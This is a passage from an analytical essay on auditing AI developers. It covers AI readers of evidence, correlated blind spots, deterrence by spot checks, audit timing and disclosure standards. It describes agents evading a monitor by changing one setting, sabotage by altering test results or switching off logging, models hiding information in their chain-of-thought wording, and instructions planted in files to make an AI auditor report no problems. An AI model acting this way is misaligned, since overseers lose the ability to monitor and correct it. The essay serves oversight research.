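| Scientific programs, instructions describing the whole problem (Dong) | 88% | 69% |
| Scientific programs, instructions describing one step (Dong) | 73% | 36% |
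| Data tables, AI reader alone (Dong) | 46% | 3% |
| Data tables, AI reader and ordinary code (Dong) | 80% | 3% |

The short programs had all passed the tests the reader could see, so only the less obvious faults were left to find. Hidden tests showed which programs were faulty, and a single reading caught 11% of the faults. Of 57 faults that the first three model families never flagged, two AI raters judged that 44 concerned behavior the written specification didn't settle. An auditor faces the same difficulty when a developer's safety policy is vague, because a reader can't reliably find violations of a rule that isn't written down.

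The reader's results on the scientific programs depended heavily on its instructions. Each program solved one step of a larger problem, and some of the reader's objections were that it didn't solve the whole problem. Rewriting the instructions to focus on that step nearly halved the false alarms but also lowered the detection rate.

Dong's test on reported results comes closest to checking a developer's own safety tests. In 49 cases, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, and in 25 others all three contained the same wrong result. Code that traced each number to its source flagged all of the 49 and none of the 25. The AI reader flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the result from the program, although two of its findings rested on wrong calculations. A developer that falsified its log and report consistently would pass the code's check, but an AI reader might catch the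 falsification if the calculation were simple enough to redo.

When checking data, the AI reader was weakest where it had to compare many rows. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, even though code can find duplicates easily. An auditor should therefore use code for counting and matching, and an AI reader for work that requires understanding.

These experiments used small files, and AI models rather than people made all the ratings. The AI reader flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, but eight of these apparent false alarms identified real mistakes that Dong had made when building the test.

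### Finding facts in a full document room

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested AI readers on a larger collection of documents. Six leading models answered 41 questions about a fictional investment firm by searching its memos, filings and reports. Most questions required linking facts from several documents, much like the case of the server whose monitor was off while sensitive work ran on it. Each model answered the questions once with only the relevant documents and once with the full collection.

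Accuracy was between 83% and 89% with the relevant documents and between 68% and 81% with the full collection. On questions that Sánchez designed to need five linked lookups, accuracy with the full collection ranged from 38% to 71%. Each correct answer also cost 1.6 to 7 times as much. But after Sánchez removed two defective questions, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear for only two of the six models.

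In the full collection, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers, or about half under a more lenient scoring method. An auditor therefore can't save much time by checking only the answers an AI reader is unsure of. While preparing the paper, Sánchez also saw one model present accurate tables alongside three false statements about the study's design, which someone checking only the tables would have missed.

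An auditor's task is harder in some ways. Sánchez's models were told exactly what to look for and nobody was trying to mislead them, whereas an auditor often has to work out which question to ask.

### When the reader and the audited model miss the same things

An AI reader adds little if it misses whatever the audited model misses. Suppose the model and the reader each miss a given fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the chance that both miss it, which in this case is

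p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If p is 10%, both miss 1% of faults when their misses are independent and 10% when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the reader is useless. Using more readers doesn't solve the problem. With n readers whose misses are equally correlated, the number of independent opinions is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44. With p still at 10%, a model and a reader would both miss about 5% of faults. The judges in that study graded text, so the figure may not apply to audits. Sánchez also found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, but the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.21 when the scoring changed.

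Ghanem and Al-Bander propose making such overlap visible by grading every audit from 0 to 3 on the quality of the evidence, who controls the auditor, and how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an audit by a regulator's appointee gets 0 if the appointee reads the evidence with the same model and tools it is auditing. If the origin of either model is secret, the technology grade can't exceed 1.

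Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much this could matter. In their example, a company's internal audit team uses a second model from the same family to look for faults the first one missed. They assume that 90% of a model's misses have causes that the two models share, so the second model catches 9.9% of those faults. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the second model catches, so 5.9% of the faults are reported. With other plausible inputs, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. These numbers all follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from field data. They illustrate the danger, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how large it is.

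Dong's results are some of the few direct measurements, and they are ambiguous. A stronger Claude model reported problems it considered serious enough to block the program in only about 4% of the faulty short programs Claude Haiku had written, compared with 30% for the OpenAI reader. This gap could reflect a shared blind spot. But when Dong counted every finding, the Claude reader flagged 59% and the OpenAI reader 34.5%, although the Claude reader also raised more false alarms. The Claude reader seems to have noticed many of the faults and judged them minor. The two readers also ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared maker.

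Adding human reviewers may help more than adding another model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers flagged largely different passages. This suggests that people notice things the models don't, though it doesn't show which reviewers were right.

### An AI reader inside protected hardware

So far the auditor has had access to the records. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes a way to audit material that the developer won't show to any outsider. An AI reader runs in protected hardware, examines the files, and answers the outside auditor's questions without releasing them. The protocol works as follows:

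1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of every file and sends the list to the AI reader. It also limits how many questions the auditor may ask, for example to 40.
2. Through hardware attestation, both sides confirm that the protected hardware is running the agreed program, whose code is public.
3. The auditor's own AI system breaks a broad question, such as whether some code does what a paper describes, into true-or-false questions.
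4. For each question, the AI reader lists, searches and opens files through the developer's system. If a file doesn't match its fingerprint, the audit stops.
5. The AI reader answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Both sides sign a running record of the exchange.
6. At the end, the AI reader encrypts a full account of its reasoning so that only the developer can open it.

The limit on questions is meant to protect the developer. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits of information, so 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits. A dishonest auditor could not extract a 256-bit secret key in one session, though it could in four if the developer allowed them. The limit also restricts honest auditors. In Rowstron's tests, seven of 21 audits took more than 40 questions, so a limit of 40 on the whole audit would have ended them early.

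Rowstron tested the system on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, with five broad questions about each. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Two of the questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether it had produced the paper's results. The answer was yes in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron thought the other five answers were justified. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the answer was no all 42 times.

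Recognizing that a program doesn't match an unrelated paper is an easy test. The other three questions were more revealing. They concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. In one case the AI reader judged the code complete, while a second AI tool found that the source files were empty shells. The second tool agreed with the AI reader on most other answers, but this is weak support because both come from the Gemini family.

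An auditor would still have to trust several parts of this system. Rowstron emulated the protected hardware rather than using it. The reader also sent the material it examined to a Gemini model running elsewhere, so the developer would have to trust that model's provider. A smaller model could run entirely inside the hardware, but Rowstron expects it to be less capable. The fingerprints show that nobody changed the files during the audit, but not that the developer included every relevant file.

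The developer could also plant instructions in the files for the AI reader to report no problems. Rowstron concedes that the system can't prevent this, and relies on the signed record to expose it later. But the outside auditor can't read the files or the AI reader's reasoning, so it may never have grounds for suspicion. An auditor with access to the files could easily check the AI reader's findings by following pointers to the evidence, but the outside auditor can't do this.

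### Does the attention limit disappear?

The best argument that AI readers remove the limit on auditors' attention is that testing a reader takes the same effort however many records there are. If a reader catches all of 300 planted cases, the auditor can estimate that it misses less than about 1% of cases of that kind, whether it then reads 100,000 transcripts or ten million.

But the test covers only one reader with one set of instructions. Adding one sentence to Dong's instructions, telling the reader to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. An auditor would have to repeat the test after any such change. It would also have to test each kind of problem separately. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared AI models with human coders before using them to label 17,930 turns of conversation. One model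 failed on the two rarest labels, so the researchers used a stronger one for those. Serious misconduct by AI agents is also likely to be rare, and an auditor has few real examples to test a reader with.

Suppose an auditor has 300 hours for the earlier pile of 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful. If it read transcripts at random, spending ten minutes on each, it would find about two harmful ones. An AI reader with the detection and false-alarm rates Sauron had on planted faults would flag 97 harmful transcripts and about 2,000 harmless ones. If pointers to the evidence cut each check to a minute, the auditor could check every flagged transcript in 35 hours and spend the other 265 reading about 1,590 unflagged ones at random. Even if it found nothing harmful in that sample, it couldn't rule out up to about 185 harmful transcripts among the unflagged ones, nearly twice as many as the AI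 reader had found.

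## How should an auditor with limited time choose what to check?

Even if an auditor checks only a few of a developer's claims, the risk of being caught gives the developer a reason not to make false ones. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the auditor is to catch a false claim and how much the developer would lose if caught.

### When random checks make honesty pay

Let G be what a developer gains from a false claim that nobody catches, F what it loses if the auditor catches it, and p the probability that the auditor does. On average the false claim earns the developer (1 − p)G − pF, while an honest claim earns it nothing extra. Honesty therefore pays when

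pF ≥ (1 − p)G.

If the auditor checks a random 10% of claims and detects every false claim it checks, p is 0.1 and F must be at least 9G. If it detects only half of the false claims it checks, p is 0.05 and F must be at least 19G.

Checking a sample of claims works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise the developer can be honest about those and exaggerate the rest without risk. The auditor can announce how many claims it will check, but it should draw them after the developer has made its claims, just as it should draw five test results itself from a developer's 100.

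Solving the condition for p gives p ≥ G/(G + F), so the auditor needs to check a claim more often when the developer would gain more by lying about it. If F is 9 for every claim, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter a lie worth 1 to the developer, but deterring a lie worth 9 takes a 50% chance.

A developer that lies once is harder to deter than one that lies often. With perfect checks on a random 10% of claims, a developer that makes ten false claims has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. If being caught once also cancels the gains from the other nine false claims, an F of about 5.4G is enough to deter it, compared with 9G for a single false claim.

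### What happens when checks fall just short

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calculates how often an agency should check applications for money when applicants know the audit rate and respond to it. In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment gets 2 but pays a penalty of 4 if caught. If the chance of being caught is p, lying brings 2 − 4p on average, which is more than the honest payment of 1 whenever p is below a quarter.

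Each check costs the agency 1. If it checks slightly fewer than a quarter of the larger claims, everyone claims the larger payment, and the agency's net benefit is about 0.25 per applicant. If it checks slightly more than a quarter, everyone is honest and the benefit is about 1.88. If it checks all the larger claims, the benefit is still 1.5. An agency that is unsure of the right rate should therefore risk checking too many claims rather than too few.

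A fixed budget also makes lying safer as more people lie. With 100 applicants and 20 checks, the agency can check 40% of the larger claims if everyone is honest, since only 50 people make them, and that is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the larger payment, the agency can check only 20%, and lying pays. Either situation can therefore persist. An auditing organization with a fixed staff could have the same problem if many developers started to exaggerate at once.

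Das and colleagues also show that a higher penalty allows proportionally fewer checks. In the example, raising the penalty from 4 to 8 lowers the required rate from a quarter to an eighth. Their model assumes that an audit always detects a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, which may not be true of an AI developer that has volunteered for an audit.

An experiment with AI agents shows how hard it is to tell deterrence from ordinary honesty. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), one GPT-4.1 agent proposed financial trades and another, the risk manager, approved or rejected them. The trader could attach up to four checkable claims to a proposal, for example that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited a set share of proposals and checked one to four claims in each.

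With a 30% audit rate, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the deterrence condition fails even if audits catch every false claim, because 0.3 × 2 is less than 0.7 × 1. Yet only 0.2% of the approved trades broke the rules. The share was 0.4% when the gain was 2 and the loss 1, and it stayed below 1% even when the risk manager never audited. The trader may have had little inclination to misreport, although Bańka and Chudziak interpret their results as evidence that spot checks deter misreporting. No proposal failed an audit that checked only one claim.

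The attached claims had a much larger effect on borderline trades that did comply with the rules. The risk manager approved over 96% of these trades with claims attached, but at most about 9% without them. Much of this gap follows from the experiment's rule that the risk manager should reject doubtful proposals that lacked checkable claims. An auditor who adopted the same rule would give developers a good reason to make their claims checkable, but would also reject some true claims.

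### What a false claim costs under a voluntary audit

Unlike a tax authority, an auditor whom the developer has invited can't fine it for lying, so F consists mainly of embarrassment, lost trust and the work of correcting the record. These losses are hard to estimate, and a company may well judge them smaller than the value of releasing a model on time. Any legal penalties would add to them.

The terms of the audit also matter, because a developer caught making a false claim keeps much of what it gained if the finding never reaches the public. In the case where p is 0.05, publishing only half of such findings lowers the effective p to 0.025 and raises the minimum F from 19G to 39G.

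Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an audit's findings, as long as the public learned the audit's purpose and dates. They expect the clause to make developers more willing to take part, but acknowledge that it would also let developers suppress bad results. Readers could compensate by treating unpublished findings as a bad sign, though the laboratory evidence suggests that many wouldn't be skeptical enough.

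A harsher penalty may also lead developers to refuse audits. A developer that refuses all audits has a p of zero, and Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary audits can expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. As long as developers can decline, a higher F deters lies only among those that still agree to an audit.

### Checking before accepting

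An auditor without the power to punish can still refuse to endorse any claim it hasn't checked. If its checks are reliable, p is then 1 for every claim it endorses, and a developer does better by being honest even if F is zero. But checking every claim takes too much time. Economists who study costly verification ask which claims are worth checking.

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers an investor who can learn what a business earned only by paying to check. If the owner's report alone determines whether the investor checks, the best contract resembles a loan. The owner owes a fixed sum, and the investor checks only when the owner claims they can't pay it. The sum must be the same for every unchecked report, or the owner would give whichever one led to the smallest payment. If earnings are equally likely to be anything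 from 0 to 100 and the owner owes 40, the investor checks 40% of the time. Townsend also noted that checking at random can cost even less.

The equivalent for an AI auditor is to check claims that would release the developer from an obligation. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model passes some level of capability. The auditor has little reason to doubt the developer if it says the model has passed that level, because it takes on extra work by saying so. The auditor should check a claim that the model is still below that level, because it lets the developer avoid the work. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold concerned a claim of this second kind.

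In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied how to choose among several claimants, as when a dean has one new post that every department wants. The dean can pay to check how valuable the post would be to a department, but can't fine anyone for exaggerating. Under the best rule, the dean chooses a favored department and a threshold, then calculates each department's net value by subtracting the cost of checking from the value it claims. If no other department's net value exceeds the threshold, the favored department gets the post unchecked. Otherwise, the dean checks the department with the highest net value and gives it the post if its claim is true.

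With a threshold of 6 and a checking cost of 1, claims of 5 and 6 from the other departments would not trigger a check, but a claim of 9 would. An auditor can do the same by choosing a default, such as keeping a developer's current safeguards in place, and checking only claims strong enough to justify departing from it. For example, the auditor could put off checking a claim that a new monitor is slightly better, but would need to check a claim that it makes human review unnecessary right away.

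Both theories assume that checking a claim reveals whether it is true. That is reasonable for a claim about a company's earnings, but much less so for a claim that a model never does something.

### When the auditor can check only one thing

Sometimes a claim has several parts and the auditor has time to check only one. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein analyzed this problem in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). In one case, a speaker's request deserves acceptance if two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both scores, but the listener can check only one.

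If the listener picks a score in advance and accepts the request when that score is at least 0.5, the verdict is wrong 25% of the time. The listener can do better by letting the speaker choose which score to show, but only if the bar is above 0.5. With a bar of t, where t is at least 0.5, the listener wrongly accepts with probability (1 − t)² and wrongly rejects with probability (2t − 1)²/2. The total error is smallest when t is 2/3, which makes the verdict wrong one time in six.

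An auditor that lets a developer pick its best evidence should therefore hold that evidence to a higher standard than evidence the auditor picked. The figure of 2/3 holds only if the scores vary in a particular way and are independent, and an AI auditor would rarely know whether either is true.

Choosing well can't always make up for checking too little. Suppose a monitor is adequate only if it covers all the agents and reliably flags harm, but the auditor has time to check only one of these. An auditor who always checks coverage will accept a monitor that covers all the agents but flags harm unreliably. One who tosses a coin to decide which to check will accept each kind of flawed monitor half the time. One who rejects every monitor will reject good ones too. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the chances of error in the three cases (a good monitor and the two flawed ones)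 add up to at least 1.

The auditor's best option is to accept errors where they are least likely to matter. If poor coverage is more common than poor flagging, it should check coverage. But a developer that learns of this has less reason to work on flagging. Penalties would make choosing by coin toss more useful. A developer with one flaw would be caught half the time, so it would not make the claim if F were at least as large as G.

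### Materiality and audit risk

Financial auditors decide what to check partly by considering which errors or omissions would be material, meaning that they could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors often start with a materiality threshold of 5% of pre-tax profit, so in a company that earns $100 million before tax, they would concentrate on errors that could add up to $5 million or more.

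AI safety has no such unit. One successful act of sabotage can matter more than a thousand minor rule violations. An auditor could instead call a fact material if it would change a decision, such as whether to release a model or which servers its agents may use. By that standard, a monitor's failure to catch most attempts to disable it would be material even if its overall catch rate was high.

Auditors then estimate audit risk, the chance that they approve accounts containing a material error. The standard formula is

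audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

In a made-up example, an auditor of an AI developer puts inherent risk at 40% and control risk at 50%. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor can allow a detection risk of 0.05/(0.4 × 0.5), or 25%. If the problem would show up in 1% of transcripts, the auditor has to read 138 at random. If the auditor finds that the developer's controls don't work at all, control risk rises to 100%, the allowed detection risk falls to 12.5%, and the auditor has to read 207. By testing the developer's controls first, the auditor can work out how much else it needs to read.

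Multiplying the three risks assumes that each is estimated for cases where the earlier safeguards have failed. An auditor that estimates its detection risk from ordinary problems may set it too low, because the problems that get past a developer's controls tend to be harder to detect. If the auditor uses an AI reader that misses everything the developer's monitor misses, detection risk for those problems is 100% and audit risk in the first example is 20% rather than 5%. Auditors of AI developers also have few past cases to help them estimate inherent risk, so the calculation is more useful for making their assumptions explicit than for measuring risk.

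*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies risk-based planning to audits by a developer's own staff or contractors, who report to its board. The paper distinguishes audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to renew, while findings about governance last longest. But a company can have sound governance on paper and still have weak technical controls. The paper's example is the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and procedures but left known software flaws unrepaired before its 2017 breach.

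### When to audit, and for how long

Gomez and colleagues cite professional guidance that suggests auditing high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. They also cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three would be released between annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a baseline, more frequent audits after serious incidents or for the highest risks, and quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

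Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organization GovAI, compare ways of timing audits by outsiders who work inside a developer:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Both sides can plan staff and costs | Time may run out with questions still open |
| Periodic | Auditors can check whether earlier problems were fixed | The developer can prepare for a known date |
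| Event-triggered | Effort goes where risk has just changed | Auditors depend on the developer to report the event |
| Unannounced | Auditors are more likely to see normal conditions | Vetting and access are hard to arrange at short notice |
| Continuous | Auditors can follow changes as they happen | It takes the most staff and may weaken independence |

Audits can also have a flexible length, ending when the auditor has completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. This leaves room for unexpected findings, but the two sides may disagree about when to stop. One-off audits at the developer's discretion are the easiest to arrange but the most open to selection bias, because a developer may invite auditors when it expects a good result.

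The deterrence condition shows how much it matters whether a developer knows the date of a visit. An auditor might visit for one week in each 13-week quarter and see only what happens during the visit. A developer that relaxes a safeguard for one week can avoid a known date, so p is zero. If the auditor picks the week at random and keeps it secret, p is 1/13 and an F of 12G is enough to deter the lapse. Reliable logs would make the date less important, since the auditor could discover the lapse afterward. Charnock and colleagues likewise expect unannounced visits to add little when the evidence is hard to manipulate.

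*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates audits with known and secret schedules. In one test, a firm reported a figure in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checked four of them. When the firm knew which four and reported honestly only in those rounds, the auditor never caught it in 30 runs. When the schedule was secret, the auditor caught the firm in every run, after an average of 1.3 rounds if the firm always exaggerated and 2.1 if it tried to guess the schedule.

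More frequent checks did not solve every problem in the simulation. When a firm based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, an exaggeration of five percentage points fell within the range the auditor attributed to chance, and four of the five audit policies missed it. The fifth caught it at the first check because it flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases, but it would also have flagged firms that really had few cases.

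Under another policy, the auditor checked every round after the first suspicious result. Against a firm that always exaggerated, this halved misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with regular checks. Against a firm that knew the regular dates, the extra audits never started, because the firm looked honest at every scheduled check. Burnat and Davidson gave their simulated firms fixed strategies, with no gains or penalties to weigh, so the results show which checks can catch which behavior but not how real companies would respond.

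Charnock and colleagues conclude that frontier developers already change fast enough to justify continuous audits, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest periodic audits of flexible length, with extra ones triggered by events. Some other industries are already inspected continuously. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps examiners at the largest banks all the time.

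### Does a permanent presence cost independence?

An auditor who works beside a developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, value their friendship or hope for a job with the developer. The auditor may also soften findings that would embarrass them. Staff may respond to the auditor's presence by censoring themselves or moving sensitive discussions to channels the auditor can't see.

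Charnock and colleagues reply that auditors can manage this risk. Others in their organization who don't work at the developer can periodically review their findings. Auditors can also rotate between companies, disclose conflicts of interest and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. American law already bars some senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from a bank they examined.

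This answers only part of the objection, because a colleague outside the company can notice that a report's conclusions are milder than its evidence, but can't easily notice a question that the resident auditor never asked. Rotating auditors helps more with unasked questions, since a newcomer is more likely to question what everyone else takes for granted, but each newcomer has to spend weeks learning the system. Short visits don't guarantee independence either, as the six-day investigation at OpenAI showed.

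## What should developers disclose, and what must they disclose by law?

Even a well-planned audit depends on how the developer words its claims, and the public depends on what the auditor reports. Researchers have proposed standards for both. Chaudhury, who found that only 21% of public claims were directly verifiable, proposes a standard for how developers write them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of the background information every audit report should give. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) deals with evidence too sensitive to publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists what developers should report about whether people can still monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

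The table compares how these proposals address the three limits on an audit: the developer's choice of evidence, claims that nobody can check, and the auditor's limited time.

| Proposal | Selection | Checkability | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim standard (Chaudhury) | Not a target | Targets vague wording, incomplete test descriptions and missing access | Not a target |
| Audit cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Show who chose the auditor and what it could see | Give the reasons, assumptions and limits behind a finding | Put the context in one place |
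| Disclosure ladder (Navaie) | Puts withheld material on a public log | Gives vetted outsiders access to sensitive evidence | Not a target |
| Five indicators (Davies and Bearman) | Fix the topics a developer must report on | Let qualified outsiders repeat the tests | Replace long records with a few figures |

All of them depend on someone filling them in honestly, so an auditor would still have to check some of the entries.

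### A claim that an auditor could check in a day

An invented claim shows the faults that Chaudhury's standard targets: "Our monitoring reliably catches sabotage by our internal agents." It doesn't define "reliably" or "sabotage", describe a test or point to any records. A checkable version might read:

> On 3 November 2026, we ran version 4.2 of our monitor once, at its production settings, on transcripts of 423 runs in which we had told version 12 of our coding model to sabotage its task. We excluded 23 runs in which the model made no attempt. Of the other 400, the monitor flagged 352 (88%). It flagged 190 of the 200 in which the model altered test results and 162 of the 200 in which the model switched off logging. The transcripts, the monitor's scores and the reason for each exclusion are in folder 14 on our evaluation server.

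An auditor with access to the server and the monitor could check this in eight hours. It would rerun the monitor on all 423 transcripts and, while that ran, read the 23 excluded transcripts, which would take almost four hours at ten minutes each. These matter because if the monitor had missed real sabotage in all of them, its catch rate would be 352/423, or 83%. Reading 15 of the other 400 at random, to confirm that they contain sabotage, would take another two and a half hours. The auditor would then have over an hour and a half to compare the flags and search the server's job records for other runs of the same test, since a developer that ran the test ten times could have reported the best result.

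This check leaves some doubt. Even if all 15 transcripts contain sabotage, up to about 18% of the 400 might not. The developer may also have tuned the monitor on these transcripts, and a better version of the claim would rule this out. The claim covers only sabotage that the model carried out on instruction, so the catch rate could be lower for sabotage it carried out without being told to. But readers of the new version can see these gaps and that the monitor is worse at catching attempts to switch off logging.

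STREAM is a standard for what developers should report so that outsiders can review a model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with people from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares developers' recent reports with the standard and argues that more detailed reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover other subjects, such as monitoring.

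### What audit reports leave out

An audit card states who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also gives their assumptions, the reasons for their methods and the limits of their findings. Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on leading models that developers and outside organizations published between October 2023 and February 2025 against this list. They scored each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 if the report gave a little information and 2 if the report covered it thoroughly.

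| Item | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limits of the findings | 1.30 |
| What the auditors tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Choice and payment of the auditors | 0.15 |

Most reports described the test but not the conditions the auditors worked under. Only seven gave any details of the auditors' access, computing power or time. Only three mentioned how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly described people hired as a human comparison group. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a finding of no dangerous behavior came after four days of work or four months.

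No report said when its findings would expire. A card might say that they expire if the developer trains the model much further or uses it for something new.

The scores measure how openly a report describes an audit, not how good the audit was. A report that states it had no outside review, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. The survey also predates the first audits inside AI companies. Wijk and colleagues' report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, disclosed the auditors' access, their time on site and METR's dependence on good relations with developers.

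Filling in a card takes time that small auditing organizations may not have, and the card may not reach the people who most need it. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who said that other auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read them closely. Several suggested tailoring the information to each group of readers.

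### Evidence that is too sensitive to publish

Some details that would help readers judge a finding would also help someone exploit it. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026. Monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring entirely by changing a single setting. Publishing the setting's name before Anthropic fixed the flaw would have been a mistake.

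Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for such material. The last column of the table applies them to a flaw of this kind.

| Level | What researchers release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: public | Code, data, test procedures and overall results | The number of flaws and how serious they are |
| 1: public with redactions | The same, without the dangerous details | A description that omits the setting |
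| 2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders | The full method, to a second auditor |
| 3: delayed release | A notice now and the material later | The full method, once the developer has fixed the flaw |

Under Navaie's rules, a committee must approve each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The members record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious that would be, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. They then describe the kind of material they withheld in a signed public log entry. Anyone can challenge a restriction, and a second committee then reviews it, with at least half its members new to the case.

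The log helps with selective reporting because readers can see that withheld evidence exists and don't have to guess whether a test was run. But it covers only what researchers bring to the committee, so a developer could still hide a bad result by never mentioning it. Navaie's code separately requires researchers to report failures and register their plans in advance, and an auditor would have to check that they had done so.

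The rules get stricter as more depends on a claim. Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label guesses as guesses and disclose conflicts of interest. If a claim is used to justify releasing a model, a standing committee has to approve any restriction and keep minutes, and someone independent has to try to refute the claim. Navaie's pilot study suggests that independent tests are rare in published research, since none of the ten alignment papers it covered cited one for its main claim. The sample was so small that the true share could still be as high as 28%, and only one person rated the papers.

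### Can people still read a model's reasoning?

Developers monitor agents partly by reading their chains of thought. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said this monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

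Davies and Bearman want developers to report five indicators, which they chose from 21 candidates. They also scored what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, and gave all three the same scores.

| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Score of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | The raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
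| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behavior that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning improves monitoring | Full |

A partial score usually means the company used only one method, gave summaries instead of raw data, or published the results in a research paper rather than with the model.

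Faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure because a model's written reasoning can mislead in three ways. The model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification. Researchers can test for this by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may also need to write something in order to think, even though the words don't reflect its thinking. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Finally, the model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case its performance should drop when researchers reword the text. No single test detects all three problems, so Davies and Bearman ask for a set of tests.

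Uplift is the difference in catch rate between a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and one that sees only the agent's actions. If the first catches 85% of harmful behavior and the second 60%, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A fall to five points could be good news, if the second monitor now catches 80%, or bad news, if the first now catches only 65%. Readers therefore need both catch rates as well as the difference.

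Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to each developer, because they want developers to be able to adopt better methods and think a fixed test would be easier to game. But each developer can then choose the test that makes it look best. Nobody can compare the results across developers either, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge. They hope that reporting several indicators will expose gaming, since a high faithfulness score would look odd beside a monitor that misses a lot.

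They also argue that developers could report all five indicators, because each has already been reported by at least one company. Their own scores offer weaker support for this, since uplift is the only indicator that any company fully disclosed.

Even full disclosure doesn't guarantee that developers will keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra drew criticism, but the company released the model anyway.

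### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit with an AI Assurance Level to show how much confidence readers should place in its conclusions. Higher levels involve longer audits, deeper access and less reliance on what the company says.

| Level | Length | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Feasible? (view in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; selected documents | Heavy | Yes |
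| 2: moderate | Months or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it | By mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Little, but the auditor assumes its monitoring tools work | Perhaps by early 2027 |
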